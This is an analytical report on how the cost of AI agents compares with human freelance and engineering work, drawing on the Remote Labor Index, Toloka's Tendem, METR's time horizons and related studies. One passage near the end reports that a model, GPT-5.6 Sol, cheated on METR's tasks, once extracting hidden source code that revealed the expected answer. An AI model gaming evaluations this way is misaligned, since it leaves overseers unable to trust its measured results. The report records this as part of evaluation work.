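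Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that passed. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects acceptably, an automation rate of 2.5%. Running the agents cost an average of $2.34 per project, which gives a direct cost ratio of 270. The table compares the price of the projects each agent completed acceptably with the cost of running it on all 240. It uses $2.34 per project for every agent because the paper gives only that average.

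| Agent | Automation rate | Price of accepted projects | Price of accepted projects ÷ cost of running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.4 |

Counting only acceptable work therefore cuts the ratio from 270 to about 3 for Manus, the best agent, and to below 1 for two of the others. A client would also have had to review all 240 deliverables to find the six acceptable ones. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes per deliverable on average, so one reviewer would need about 46 hours. At $22 an hour, the review would cost about $1,000 and Manus's ratio would fall to 1.1. At GDPval's rate of $54 an hour, it would fall to 0.6.

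Review was quick because most of the work was obviously bad. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and they had the professional's version for comparison. Mazeika and colleagues expect review to take longer as the agents improve.

GPT-5's automation rate of 1.7% is far below the 39% it achieved on GDPval. The index's projects take longer, at 28.9 hours against 6.7 for GDPval's tasks, and many require the model to work with images, sound or 3D software. Mazeika and colleagues also left out most categories of writing, partly because AI models could already do many of those projects. This makes the index harder than the freelance market as a whole, so its ratios are probably lower than those a typical client would get.

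On the other hand, the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham point out that its projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could do a whole job.

### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings that ignores unacceptable work, which they call autoflation. For each project, they take the cheapest way of getting an acceptable result, whether from the professional or from any of the agents. If an agent's work fails, they set its cost to infinity, so the professional's price applies. Autoflation is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls:

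autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) ÷ (sum of the human prices)

An autoflation of *a* corresponds to a cost ratio of 1 / (1 − *a*) for the whole set of projects. This ratio can differ greatly from the direct ratio, as an invented example with three projects shows.

| Project | Human price | AI cost | Acceptable? | Cheapest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | Yes | $5 |
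| Floor plan | $200 | $5 | No | $200 |
| Animated video | $700 | $5 | No | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | $15 | | $905 |

The direct cost ratio is 1,000 / 15, or 67. Autoflation is 9.5%, so the cost ratio for the set is 1.1.

In the 2025 results, autoflation can't have been much below 1%, because Manus alone completed projects worth 1.2% of the total. It can't have been above 4.6%, even if no two agents succeeded on the same project, so the cost ratio for the whole set was between about 1.01 and 1.05.

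Autoflation still slightly overstates the savings from using agents. It ignores the cost of the failed runs, $10 in the example, and the cost of checking which results are acceptable. It also uses the cost of the cheapest successful agent for each project, but a client would have to choose an agent before knowing which would succeed, or pay for several.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard of the company that helped build the index, uses a different measure called "cost savings". It averages the percentage saved on each project, counting failures as zero. In the example, the savings are 95%, 0% and 0%, which average 32%, more than three times the autoflation. The average gives a $100 logo as much weight as a $700 video, so it overstates the share of money saved when agents succeed mainly on cheap projects. That was the case in 2025, when the six projects Manus completed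 were worth $287 on average, less than half the average for the whole set.

### The rates in 2026

The automation rate has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.2%, for Opus 4.6. These figures don't cover models released since July.

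Some accounts give a higher rate for Fable 5, such as the 16.1% (35 of 218 projects) that Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only the projects that the evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. The lower rate corresponds to 38 of 240 projects.

The agents also had far more resources than in 2025. They ran on a computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in 2025. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects the setup and the budget as well as the models.

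With larger budgets, the cost of running the agents starts to matter. The table shows how much an agent could spend on each project before its total cost exceeded the price of the projects it completed acceptably. For Fable 5 this is 15.8% of $633, or $100. The last column shows what the cost ratio for the whole set would be if the agent and the review were free, which is the highest possible ratio.

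| Model | Accepted projects | Budget per project | Break-even spending per project | Ceiling on the cost ratio for all 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | $50 | $40 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | $50 | $53 | 1.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | $150 | $100 | 1.19 |

If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, running it would have cost 1.5 times what the accepted work was worth. It almost certainly spent less, since the Center for AI Safety chose limits that the agents would not reach on too many projects. But the Center published only the limits, not the average spending, so running Fable 5 could have cost more or less than the accepted work was worth. Even the direct cost ratio could now be as low as 4 ($633 / $150), compared with 270 in 2025.

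The last two columns assume that the accepted projects have average prices. That was wrong in 2025 but may be closer to the truth now. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, and longer projects usually have higher prices. On GDPval, however, win rates fell as tasks got longer. Only 38 projects were accepted, so one or two very large ones could change the result a lot.

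A client could do better than these figures by sending agents only the kinds of project they are good at. An agent that spent $50 each on ten $200 logos and got six right would have produced $1,200 of acceptable work for $500. However, it is hard to know in advance which projects agents will do well, and a project's length does not help predict this.

The ratio also depends on who decides what is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on older models. It was much too generous on the two newer models it hadn't seen, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people accepted 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model, when opened, was visibly crude and had no textures. Using the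 AI judge's verdicts would raise GPT-5.5's ceiling from 1.07 to 1.22, above Fable 5's ceiling under human evaluation.

### AI with human checkers

The Remote Labor Index treats the professional's work as acceptable by definition, because it is the standard for judging all other work. In practice, the work a client gets from a freelancer may not be acceptable. Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) is one of the few evaluations that grade people's work on the same scale as the AI's. It also grades a combination of the two, a service called Tendem in which an AI agent does most of a task and human experts step in when it is uncertain, correct its work and check the result. Toloka sells this service, so it is evaluating its own product.

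Toloka commissioned 94 tasks like those clients post on freelance sites, such as collecting business contacts, cleaning up data and writing market research reports. It gave each task to ChatGPT Agent, a freelancer on Upwork and Tendem. One expert then graded the three results without knowing where they came from. "Good" meant ready for the client, "mediocre" meant the work needed some edits, and "bad" meant it needed substantial rework.

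| | ChatGPT Agent | Upwork freelancer | Tendem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40.4% | 53.2% | 74.5% |
| Mediocre | 19.1% | 25.5% | 16.0% |
| Bad | 36.2% | 21.3% | 8.5% |
| Declined the task | 4.3% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Median price | n/a | $50 | $32 |
| Average price | n/a | $48 | $69 |
| Median time to delivery | 0.1 hours | 35.0 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Average time to delivery | 0.2 hours | 52.7 hours | 25.7 hours |

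Almost half of the freelancers' work was not ready for the client. Toloka generally picked the cheapest applicant with a job success rate above 80% on Upwork, or a promising newcomer, so better-paid freelancers would probably have done better. Even so, an evaluation that assumes every human deliverable is good will understate the cost of acceptable human work.

Toloka emphasises the median price, which is 36% lower for Tendem than for the freelancers, a cost ratio of 1.6. On average, however, Tendem cost 44% more than the freelancers, a cost ratio of 0.69, because a few difficult tasks needed a lot of expert time. The median describes a typical task, but a client who bought all 94 tasks would have paid about $6,500 for Tendem and $4,500 for the freelancers.

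Tendem also delivered more good work for that money, about 70 good results against the freelancers' 50. Dividing the average price by the share of good results gives $93 per good result for Tendem and $90 for the freelancers, so the ratio of freelancer cost to Tendem cost is 0.97. If mediocre work also counts as acceptable, the ratio drops to 0.80, because the freelancers produced more of it. The experts raised the quality of the AI's work well above the freelancers', but their cost used up the savings.

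The comparison probably favours Tendem in two ways. Tendem's price is what Toloka spent on expert labour and AI usage, whereas the freelancers' price is what a client pays, and a Tendem customer would presumably pay Toloka's margin as well. Toloka also wrote the grading criteria and recruited the graders. Each task had only one grader, so agreement between graders can't be measured. However, the graders couldn't see which system had produced the work, Toloka spot-checked a large share of the grades, and it published the tasks and outputs so that others can check them.

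Tendem's advantage in time is clearer. It delivered about twice as fast as the freelancers by both median and average time. ChatGPT Agent was roughly 260 times as fast as the freelancers on average, with a wide margin of error because Toloka rounds its times to a tenth of an hour. Toloka recorded how long the client waited, not how long anyone worked, so these are not time ratios in the usual sense. The freelancers' median of 26.8 hours between starting and delivering a $50 job mostly reflects time spent sleeping and working for other clients. The comparison matters to a client with a deadline, but it is a poor measure of how much labour the AI saved.

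ChatGPT Agent did good work on 40.4% of Toloka's tasks, which were mostly text and data work and much cheaper than the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients would have accepted its work on 1.3% of those projects. The same agent could therefore save a client a lot of money on one kind of freelance work and little or nothing on another.

A client could also try the agent first and hire a freelancer only when the agent's work isn't good. If running the agent costs almost nothing, the average price would be 59.6% of $48, or about $29. The client would get good work on about 72% of the tasks, nearly as many as with Tendem, at less than half the price. The cost ratio would rise to about 1.7, or 2.3 per good result.

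The estimate is optimistic for two reasons. It assumes that freelancers do as well on the tasks the agent failed as on the rest, although the failed tasks are probably harder. It also assumes that the client can tell good work from bad for free. At GDPval's wage of $54 an hour, spending 22 minutes checking each of the agent's results would raise the average to the freelancers' $48.

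## What AI agents cost per hour of human work on METR's tasks

METR has tested leading models from GPT-2 (2019) onwards on tasks with known human times, so its data can be used to track how cost ratios change between model generations. METR doesn't publish a cost ratio, but two outside analyses have derived one from its data. Their figures for GPT-5 differ by a factor of more than 100.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

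METR's current collection has 228 software tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. Each task has a length, the time a professional needs to do it. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure, can be written as:

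chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The exponent *β*, which differs between agents, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8, so on the curve, the model has a 29% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

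Every task affects the fit used to estimate an agent's time horizon. If an agent with a two-hour horizon starts to succeed on more eight-hour tasks, its horizon rises, even if it does no better on two-hour tasks. Much of the disagreement about cost comes from this effect.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

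### Why METR doesn't publish a ratio

METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it gives each agent enough tokens that its success rate stops rising. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, but its success rate rose only modestly beyond 5 million. A run that used the whole budget would cost more than six times as much as one that stopped at 5 million. For other models, METR's budget was only just enough. Total spending therefore depends on how cautiously METR sets the budget as well as on the cost of the work.

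The original paper, by Kwa and colleagues, priced human work at $143.61 an hour, based on what a mid-level Google engineer earns. Counting only successful runs, the agent cost less than a tenth as much as the human in more than four out of five, a direct cost ratio above 10.

METR's agents typically work several times faster than people. METR attributes this largely to their taking fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. The speedup is far below GPT-5's direct time ratio of 90 on GDPval. METR's agents probably spend more of their time running and debugging programs, which a faster model wouldn't shorten.

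### Ord's hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) avoids the problem of METR's generous budgets by using a chart from METR's report on GPT-5. The chart shows the horizon each agent reaches at different budgets per task, counting any run that hasn't finished within the budget as a failure.

Ord divides the budget by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. An agent that needs a $10 budget to reach a two-hour horizon costs $5 an hour. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. Ord then marks two points on each agent's curve:

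- The **sweet spot** is where the leftmost of these lines just touches the curve. It gives the agent's lowest hourly cost.
- The **saturation point** is where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord says that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

An invented agent shows how the hourly cost changes along the curve:

| Budget per task | Time horizon | Cost per hour of human work |
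|---|---|---|
| $1 | 15 minutes | $4 |
| $2 | 1 hour | $2 (sweet spot) |
| $10 | 2 hours | $5 |
| $40 | 2.3 hours | $17 (near saturation) |

Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing returns set in. Strictly, it is the point where the average gain per dollar is highest, and the gain from each extra dollar starts to shrink a little earlier.

A human engineer's curve is nearly straight because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Ord reads the human rate off the chart as $120 an hour at best. The last column below divides $120 by each agent's rate.

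| Agent and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Direct cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sweet spot | $0.40 | 300 |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | $13 | 9 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 9 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 3 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 1 |
| o3, its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 0.34 |

The budget can matter as much as the model. Grok 4's cost ratio is 300 at its sweet spot and 9 at its plateau. GPT-5's figures imply a budget of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon, so a budget about 25 times as large less than tripled the horizon.

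Ord also found that agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, cost ratios at the frontier are falling, part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing, and agents' use in real work will lag further behind their measured horizons.

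Ord gave several reasons for caution. The chart covers only a selection of models, and some curves jump at the end because the agents didn't submit an answer until they had almost run out of budget. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's models cost so much more than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR had apparently estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of the older, more expensive o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If GPT-5 were five times cheaper, its human-to-AI cost ratio on two-hour tasks would be 5 instead of 1.

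This matters a great deal for his conclusion, because o3 and GPT-5 are the agents that make the most recent models look expensive.

### Longer tasks and later prices

An agent's cost per task can rise for two reasons, which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, separates in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). The agent may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more computing for the same task. An agent that goes from $1 on a one-hour task to $8 on an eight-hour task still costs $1 per hour of human work, so its cost relative to a person's is unchanged. Only using more computing for the same task brings an agent's cost closer to a person's.

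Greenblatt illustrated this with invented curves. He suspected that progress in 2025 came mostly from models completing longer tasks at a similar share of human cost. Ord replied in the comments that the sweet spots and saturation points could become more expensive per hour even on Greenblatt's curves, though he wasn't sure what to make of this.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a different objection, that Ord's analysis doesn't show how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper, because he compared only models that were the best available when they came out. Epoch estimates very roughly that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so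 the total cost fell threefold in those eight months.

At Epoch's rate, o3's $350 an hour would fall to between $35 and $70 a year later for the same horizon, and the cost ratio would rise from 0.34 to between 1.7 and 3.4. Epoch warns that the rate may be inflated, because smaller, cheaper models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Such a decline in cost doesn't contradict Ord's claim, because costs at the frontier could rise with each release while the cost of last year's abilities falls.

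### Pricing the runs that succeeded

A 2026 reply to Ord tested his claim on METR's public data for individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated the cost of each run by multiplying the run's tokens by the model's price, and compared that with the human cost of the same task. For each model, it took the median over successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon.

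Current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as humans. The reply calls this share the "cost ratio"; in this report's terms, the direct cost ratio is about 33. The share did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The result was the same for narrower and wider selections of tasks and at the 80% horizon, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive at that horizon.

A second test estimated how much of the progress would remain under a strict spending limit. For each task length, it multiplied the chance that an agent completes the task by the chance that a completed task stays under the limit. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task length for which this product is at least 50%.

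Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a one-hour task, and 80% of its successes at that length are within the cost limit. Its chance of succeeding within the limit is 56%, which is above 50%, so one hour is affordable. If the figures for two hours are 55% and 85%, that chance is 47%, so the affordable horizon is between one and two hours.

The cost limits ranged from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost, or minimum human-to-AI cost ratios of 4 to 32. From 2024 on, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every limit, and at about the same pace with no limit. Some models dropped out under the strictest limits, so those trends are based on fewer models.

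### Why the results for GPT-5 differ

The reply found that GPT-5's median successful run on a task that takes humans one to two hours cost $1.29. At the midpoint of 1.5 hours, that is $0.86 per hour of human work, compared with Ord's $120.

The first is the curve itself. On METR's chart, GPT-5 needed about $240 per task to reach a two-hour horizon. On the reply's redrawn curve, which uses GPT-5's own prices and METR's updated data, about $10 was enough. This step accounts for most of the gap, which supports Ord's suspicion about the OpenAI prices.

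The second is what goes into the numerator. Ord divides the most that any run may spend by the horizon, but a run on a task near the horizon may finish long before it reaches the limit. An invented agent makes this easier to see:

1. Whenever the agent succeeds, it spends $1 per hour of human work, so a two-hour task costs $2 and an eight-hour task costs $8.
2. It succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks and on a few of the eight-hour ones. With no limit on spending, its horizon is two hours.
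3. With a limit of $2 per task, all its successes on longer tasks turn into failures. The fitted curve drops, and the horizon falls below two hours.
4. To get the full two-hour horizon back, the limit has to be $8.
5. Ord's method divides $8 by two hours and gives $4 an hour, although no successful run cost more than $1 an hour.

The reply shows the same thing happening with GPT-5. Once the budget passes $10, most of the gain in its horizon comes from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Here are the three calculations side by side, again with a human rate of $120:

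| Calculation for GPT-5 | Cost | Human hours | Cost per hour | Direct cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's method, METR's original chart | $240 budget | 2 | $120 | 1 |
| Ord's method, corrected prices and newer data | about $10 budget | 2 | about $5 | about 24 |
| Median successful run | $1.29 | about 1.5 | $0.86 | about 140 |

Across the models in the reply, Ord's method gave an hourly cost 9 to 64 times higher than that of the median successful run. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend or hide a real one.

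### What failed runs cost

The cost of the median successful run excludes failed runs, which a customer also has to pay for. On tasks at its horizon, an agent fails about once for every success. If each of GPT-5's failures used up the whole $10, a success would cost $11.29, or about $7.50 per hour of human work, and the cost ratio would be 16 instead of 140.

That is close to the result of Ord's method with corrected prices. Dividing the budget by the horizon therefore gives a fair estimate for an agent that keeps working until its budget runs out, but an overestimate for one that spends little when it fails. In the reply's analysis, including failed runs hardly changed the median for most models but raised it for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they didn't solve.

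A median can also leave out expensive failures. If six runs in ten cost $1 and the other four fail at a $10 limit, the median is $1, but the customer pays an average of $4.60 per run.

This objection applies less to the affordable horizon. If a customer stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost, a failed run can't cost more than that. At a 50% success rate, one success takes two runs on average, which together cost at most 1/16 of the human cost, so the direct cost ratio is at least 16 with failures included. Horizons under that limit still doubled about every three months, which is the best evidence in the reply that progress on METR's tasks hasn't depended on spending a growing share of the human cost.

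Ord remarks that $350 an hour is a lot to pay for an agent that fails half the time. But counting only the agent's failures would overstate its relative cost, because METR's human times leave out people's failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues attribute some of those failures to a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving on to other tasks.

### Cheap successes, token prices and scaffolds

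The reply has other weak points, some of which its author acknowledges. Agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the figure of 3% may be too low for a typical task. In METR's data, successful runs cost a smaller share of the human price as tasks got longer, which probably reflects this selection rather than greater efficiency. The 80% horizon is a useful check because agents complete most tasks of that length, so selection matters less. Agents' costs at that length were still well below human costs.

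The token prices are rough. METR's data record only the total number of tokens per run, so the reply uses the simple average of each model's input and output prices, which assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. Agents usually read far more than they write, because they reread their earlier work at every step. The reply also uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, which charged $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice Anthropic's own prices.

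If nine tokens in ten were input, a million tokens would cost $4.20 at Anthropic's prices, but $18 by the reply's method. Errors of this kind make agents look too expensive, so the true cost ratios may be higher than 33. The author compared the estimates with a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded, and found the estimates reasonable.

The effect on the trend could also go the other way. Newer models write more hidden reasoning, which counts as output, and output costs more than input. If the share of output rose from 10% to 30%, the true price per million tokens in the example would rise from $4.20 to $6.60, but an average price would not reflect the increase. A rise of about 60% is small next to horizons that have doubled many times, but leaving it out could hide a slow increase in cost relative to people.

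Differences in scaffolds are harder to correct for. Most of the models in the 2025 paper used a simple scaffold that writes one command at a time. For o1, Kwa and colleagues used one that writes a plan, proposes six possible commands, scores each twice and runs the best. This must use many more tokens per step, so some of o1's high cost comes from the scaffold. METR warns that comparing token use between models can mislead for this reason.

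The scaffold also affects the horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, but METR estimated less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex, on a slightly different set of tasks. The reply reports finding no data with the scaffold held fixed and argues that scaffolds would have to change costs manyfold to create or hide a trend. This is probably right across all generations of models, but less likely to hold between neighbouring ones.

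### Redoing the failed half

At the 50% horizon, an agent with a direct cost ratio of 33 still fails half the tasks. If an engineer does those, the whole batch costs 53% of the human price (3% for the agent and 50% for the engineer), a ratio of 1.9. The ratio for the batch would be 2.0 with GPT-5's direct ratio of 140, and 0.67 with Ord's original figure for GPT-5. The two analyses therefore differ on whether an agent at its horizon saves money, but the most it could save on the batch is half.

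The reply suggests retrying the failures, which is cheap at 3% a run. But in METR's results for tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore complete only about two thirds of the tasks, and the ratio could not exceed about 3.

The cost of using agents also includes finding out which runs failed. METR's main tasks come with programs that score the result, so no one has to check it by hand. In a small side study, Kwa and colleagues used real issues from METR's own software, and staff had to read the agents' code. The maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution, and outside contractors took 8.

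Both groups attempted four of the issues. OpenAI's o1 did well on two of them and scored zero on the other two. The table's figures are for a hypothetical case in which people reviewed one o1 solution for each issue, accepted the two good ones and did the other two themselves.

| | Maintainers | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Doing all four issues | 35 minutes | 356 minutes |
| Reviewing four o1 solutions | 14 minutes | 32 minutes |
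| Doing the two issues o1 failed | 25 minutes | 206 minutes |
| Review-adjusted time ratio | 0.90 | 1.5 |

The same agent would have slowed the maintainers slightly and saved the contractors a third of their time. The sample is tiny, the model dates from 2024, and the table leaves out o1's running time. The contractors also didn't fully solve two of the issues. But the comparison shows how little time an agent can save a fast expert. Three of the four issues took the maintainers only five minutes each, so reviewing an agent's solution took most of the time they would have needed to write their own.

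### Models released since

METR's more recent results don't settle the argument about costs. In May 2026, its time horizons page covered models up to Claude Mythos Preview but had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR treated these runs:

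| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | Hourly cost for a $100 budget (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | $8.85 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | $1.41 |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | less than $0.37 |

METR doesn't consider any of the three horizons robust, and even under the usual rule, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR's report gives no cost per task, so the last column applies Ord's method to the same invented budget. The resulting hourly cost varies by a factor of 24, even without any disagreement about prices.

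A time horizon also does not include spending, so two agents with the same time horizon can have very different costs. METR (2026) has since proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which human effort becomes more cost-effective than an agent.

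## How the ratio changes with the size of the budget

A cost ratio is easiest to interpret when a task has an end, like fixing a bug or writing a memo. But in a lot of research and engineering, such as making a program run faster, a team can always spend more to get a slightly better result, so the ratio depends on the budget. On this kind of open-ended work, agents have tended to beat people at small budgets and fall behind at large ones.

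### RE-Bench and PaperBench

Some of the first evidence came from METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven machine learning problems that people worked on for about eight hours. Agents scored higher than people when time or money was limited, but people overtook them as either increased. The spending totals left out the cost of the computing needed to run experiments.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on longer work. Agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, without the papers' code. The papers' authors helped write marking schemes with 8,316 items in total, and an AI model marked each item as passed or failed. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning tried four of the papers, with three attempts per paper.

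OpenAI's o1 made most of its progress in the first hour of a 36-hour run. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading, and pulled ahead after about 24 hours of work. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

People needed about 24 hours of work to match the score o1 had mostly reached in one hour, a time ratio of very roughly 24. A 12-hour o1 run cost about $400, or about $33 for the first hour. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, 24 hours of human work would cost $3,600, a direct cost ratio of about 100. Neither ratio can be calculated at a score of 41.4% because o1 never reached it. Raising o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours increased its average score across all 20 papers only from 24.4% to 26.0% and cost roughly $800 more per paper.

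The crossover at 24 hours is approximate. The human score is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average, which favours the human experts. But the human hours include time when experiments ran unattended, so 24 hours overstates the labour. The experts could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

### The expenditure horizon and the cost saving

The expenditure horizon, which METR proposed in July 2026, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR also defines the cost saving as the most money an agent can save compared with paying a person for the same result.

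If *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) are the scores that an agent and a human reach by spending *x* dollars, METR defines the two measures as follows:

- expenditure horizon = the largest *x* for which *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≥ *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)
- cost saving = the largest value of (human cost of reaching *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)) − *x*, over all *x*

In an invented example, a person makes a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent. An agent makes it 0.5% faster after spending a total of $100, 1% after $800 and 1.2% after $3,000, and gains almost nothing beyond that.

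| Agent's spending | Speedup | Human cost of the same speedup | Cost ratio | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.5% | $1,250 | 12.5 | $1,150 |
| $800 | 1.0% | $2,500 | 3.1 | $1,700 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | 1.0 | $0 |
| $6,000 | 1.25% | $3,125 | 0.52 | −$2,875 |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000, and the cost saving is $1,700 when the agent has spent $800. The ratio is highest at the smallest budget, although the agent has saved less money at that point. An employer saves the most by stopping the agent at about $800, because beyond that a dollar buys more improvement from a person.

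If the person then continues from the agent's result at the same rate, a 2% speedup costs $800 + $2,500 = $3,300 instead of $5,000, a ratio of 1.5. A 10% speedup costs $23,300 instead of $25,000, a ratio of 1.07. The agent saves $1,700 in both cases, so the ratio for the whole project moves towards 1 as the project grows.

Neither measure always works. The horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, and it doesn't exist if the agent beats people at every budget. In that case, a cost ratio at a fixed score would still be usable.

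### Why a second run adds less

If an agent beats a person at $800, an employer might expect to get twice the gain by running it twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People can reach every apple but pick more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is:

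*λ* e<sup>−(*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> + *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>)</sup> + (1 − *λ*) e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>

Here *λ* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so increasing it doesn't help find the high apples.

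Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, 30 of them within an agent's reach. A person finds about 1% of the remaining improvements per $1,000, and the agent searches ten times as fast on those it can reach. The model then gives these results:

- The first $13,500 spent on the agent finds about 22 improvements, which would cost about $25,000 in human work.
- The next $13,500 finds only about 6 more.
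- The employer should switch to people after the first $13,500, and the expenditure horizon is about $34,000.

A more capable model could find a new batch of ideas that earlier models couldn't reach. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation of agents to produce a jump in progress, with human work continuing between jumps. They leave out people who use agents as assistants, and they assume that people search at random instead of pursuing the most promising ideas.

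### The human cost in the NanoGPT trial

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 graphics chips. The model has to reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR interviewed two contributors, who together hold 25 of the records, about six of them. They recalled spending 142 hours on the six for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code changes and discussion, which came to about 10 hours per 1%. For the six records, the AI's total was 37% below the contributors' total, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which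 METR rounded to $2,500.

The two estimates agree partly because METR used the first to correct the second. They can still differ a lot on a single record, such as one where the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the AI estimated about seven.

METR probably underestimated the human cost. It left out the time one contributor spent on background thinking and conversations, which he put at about 500 hours over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. Three of the six records also drew on other people's published research.

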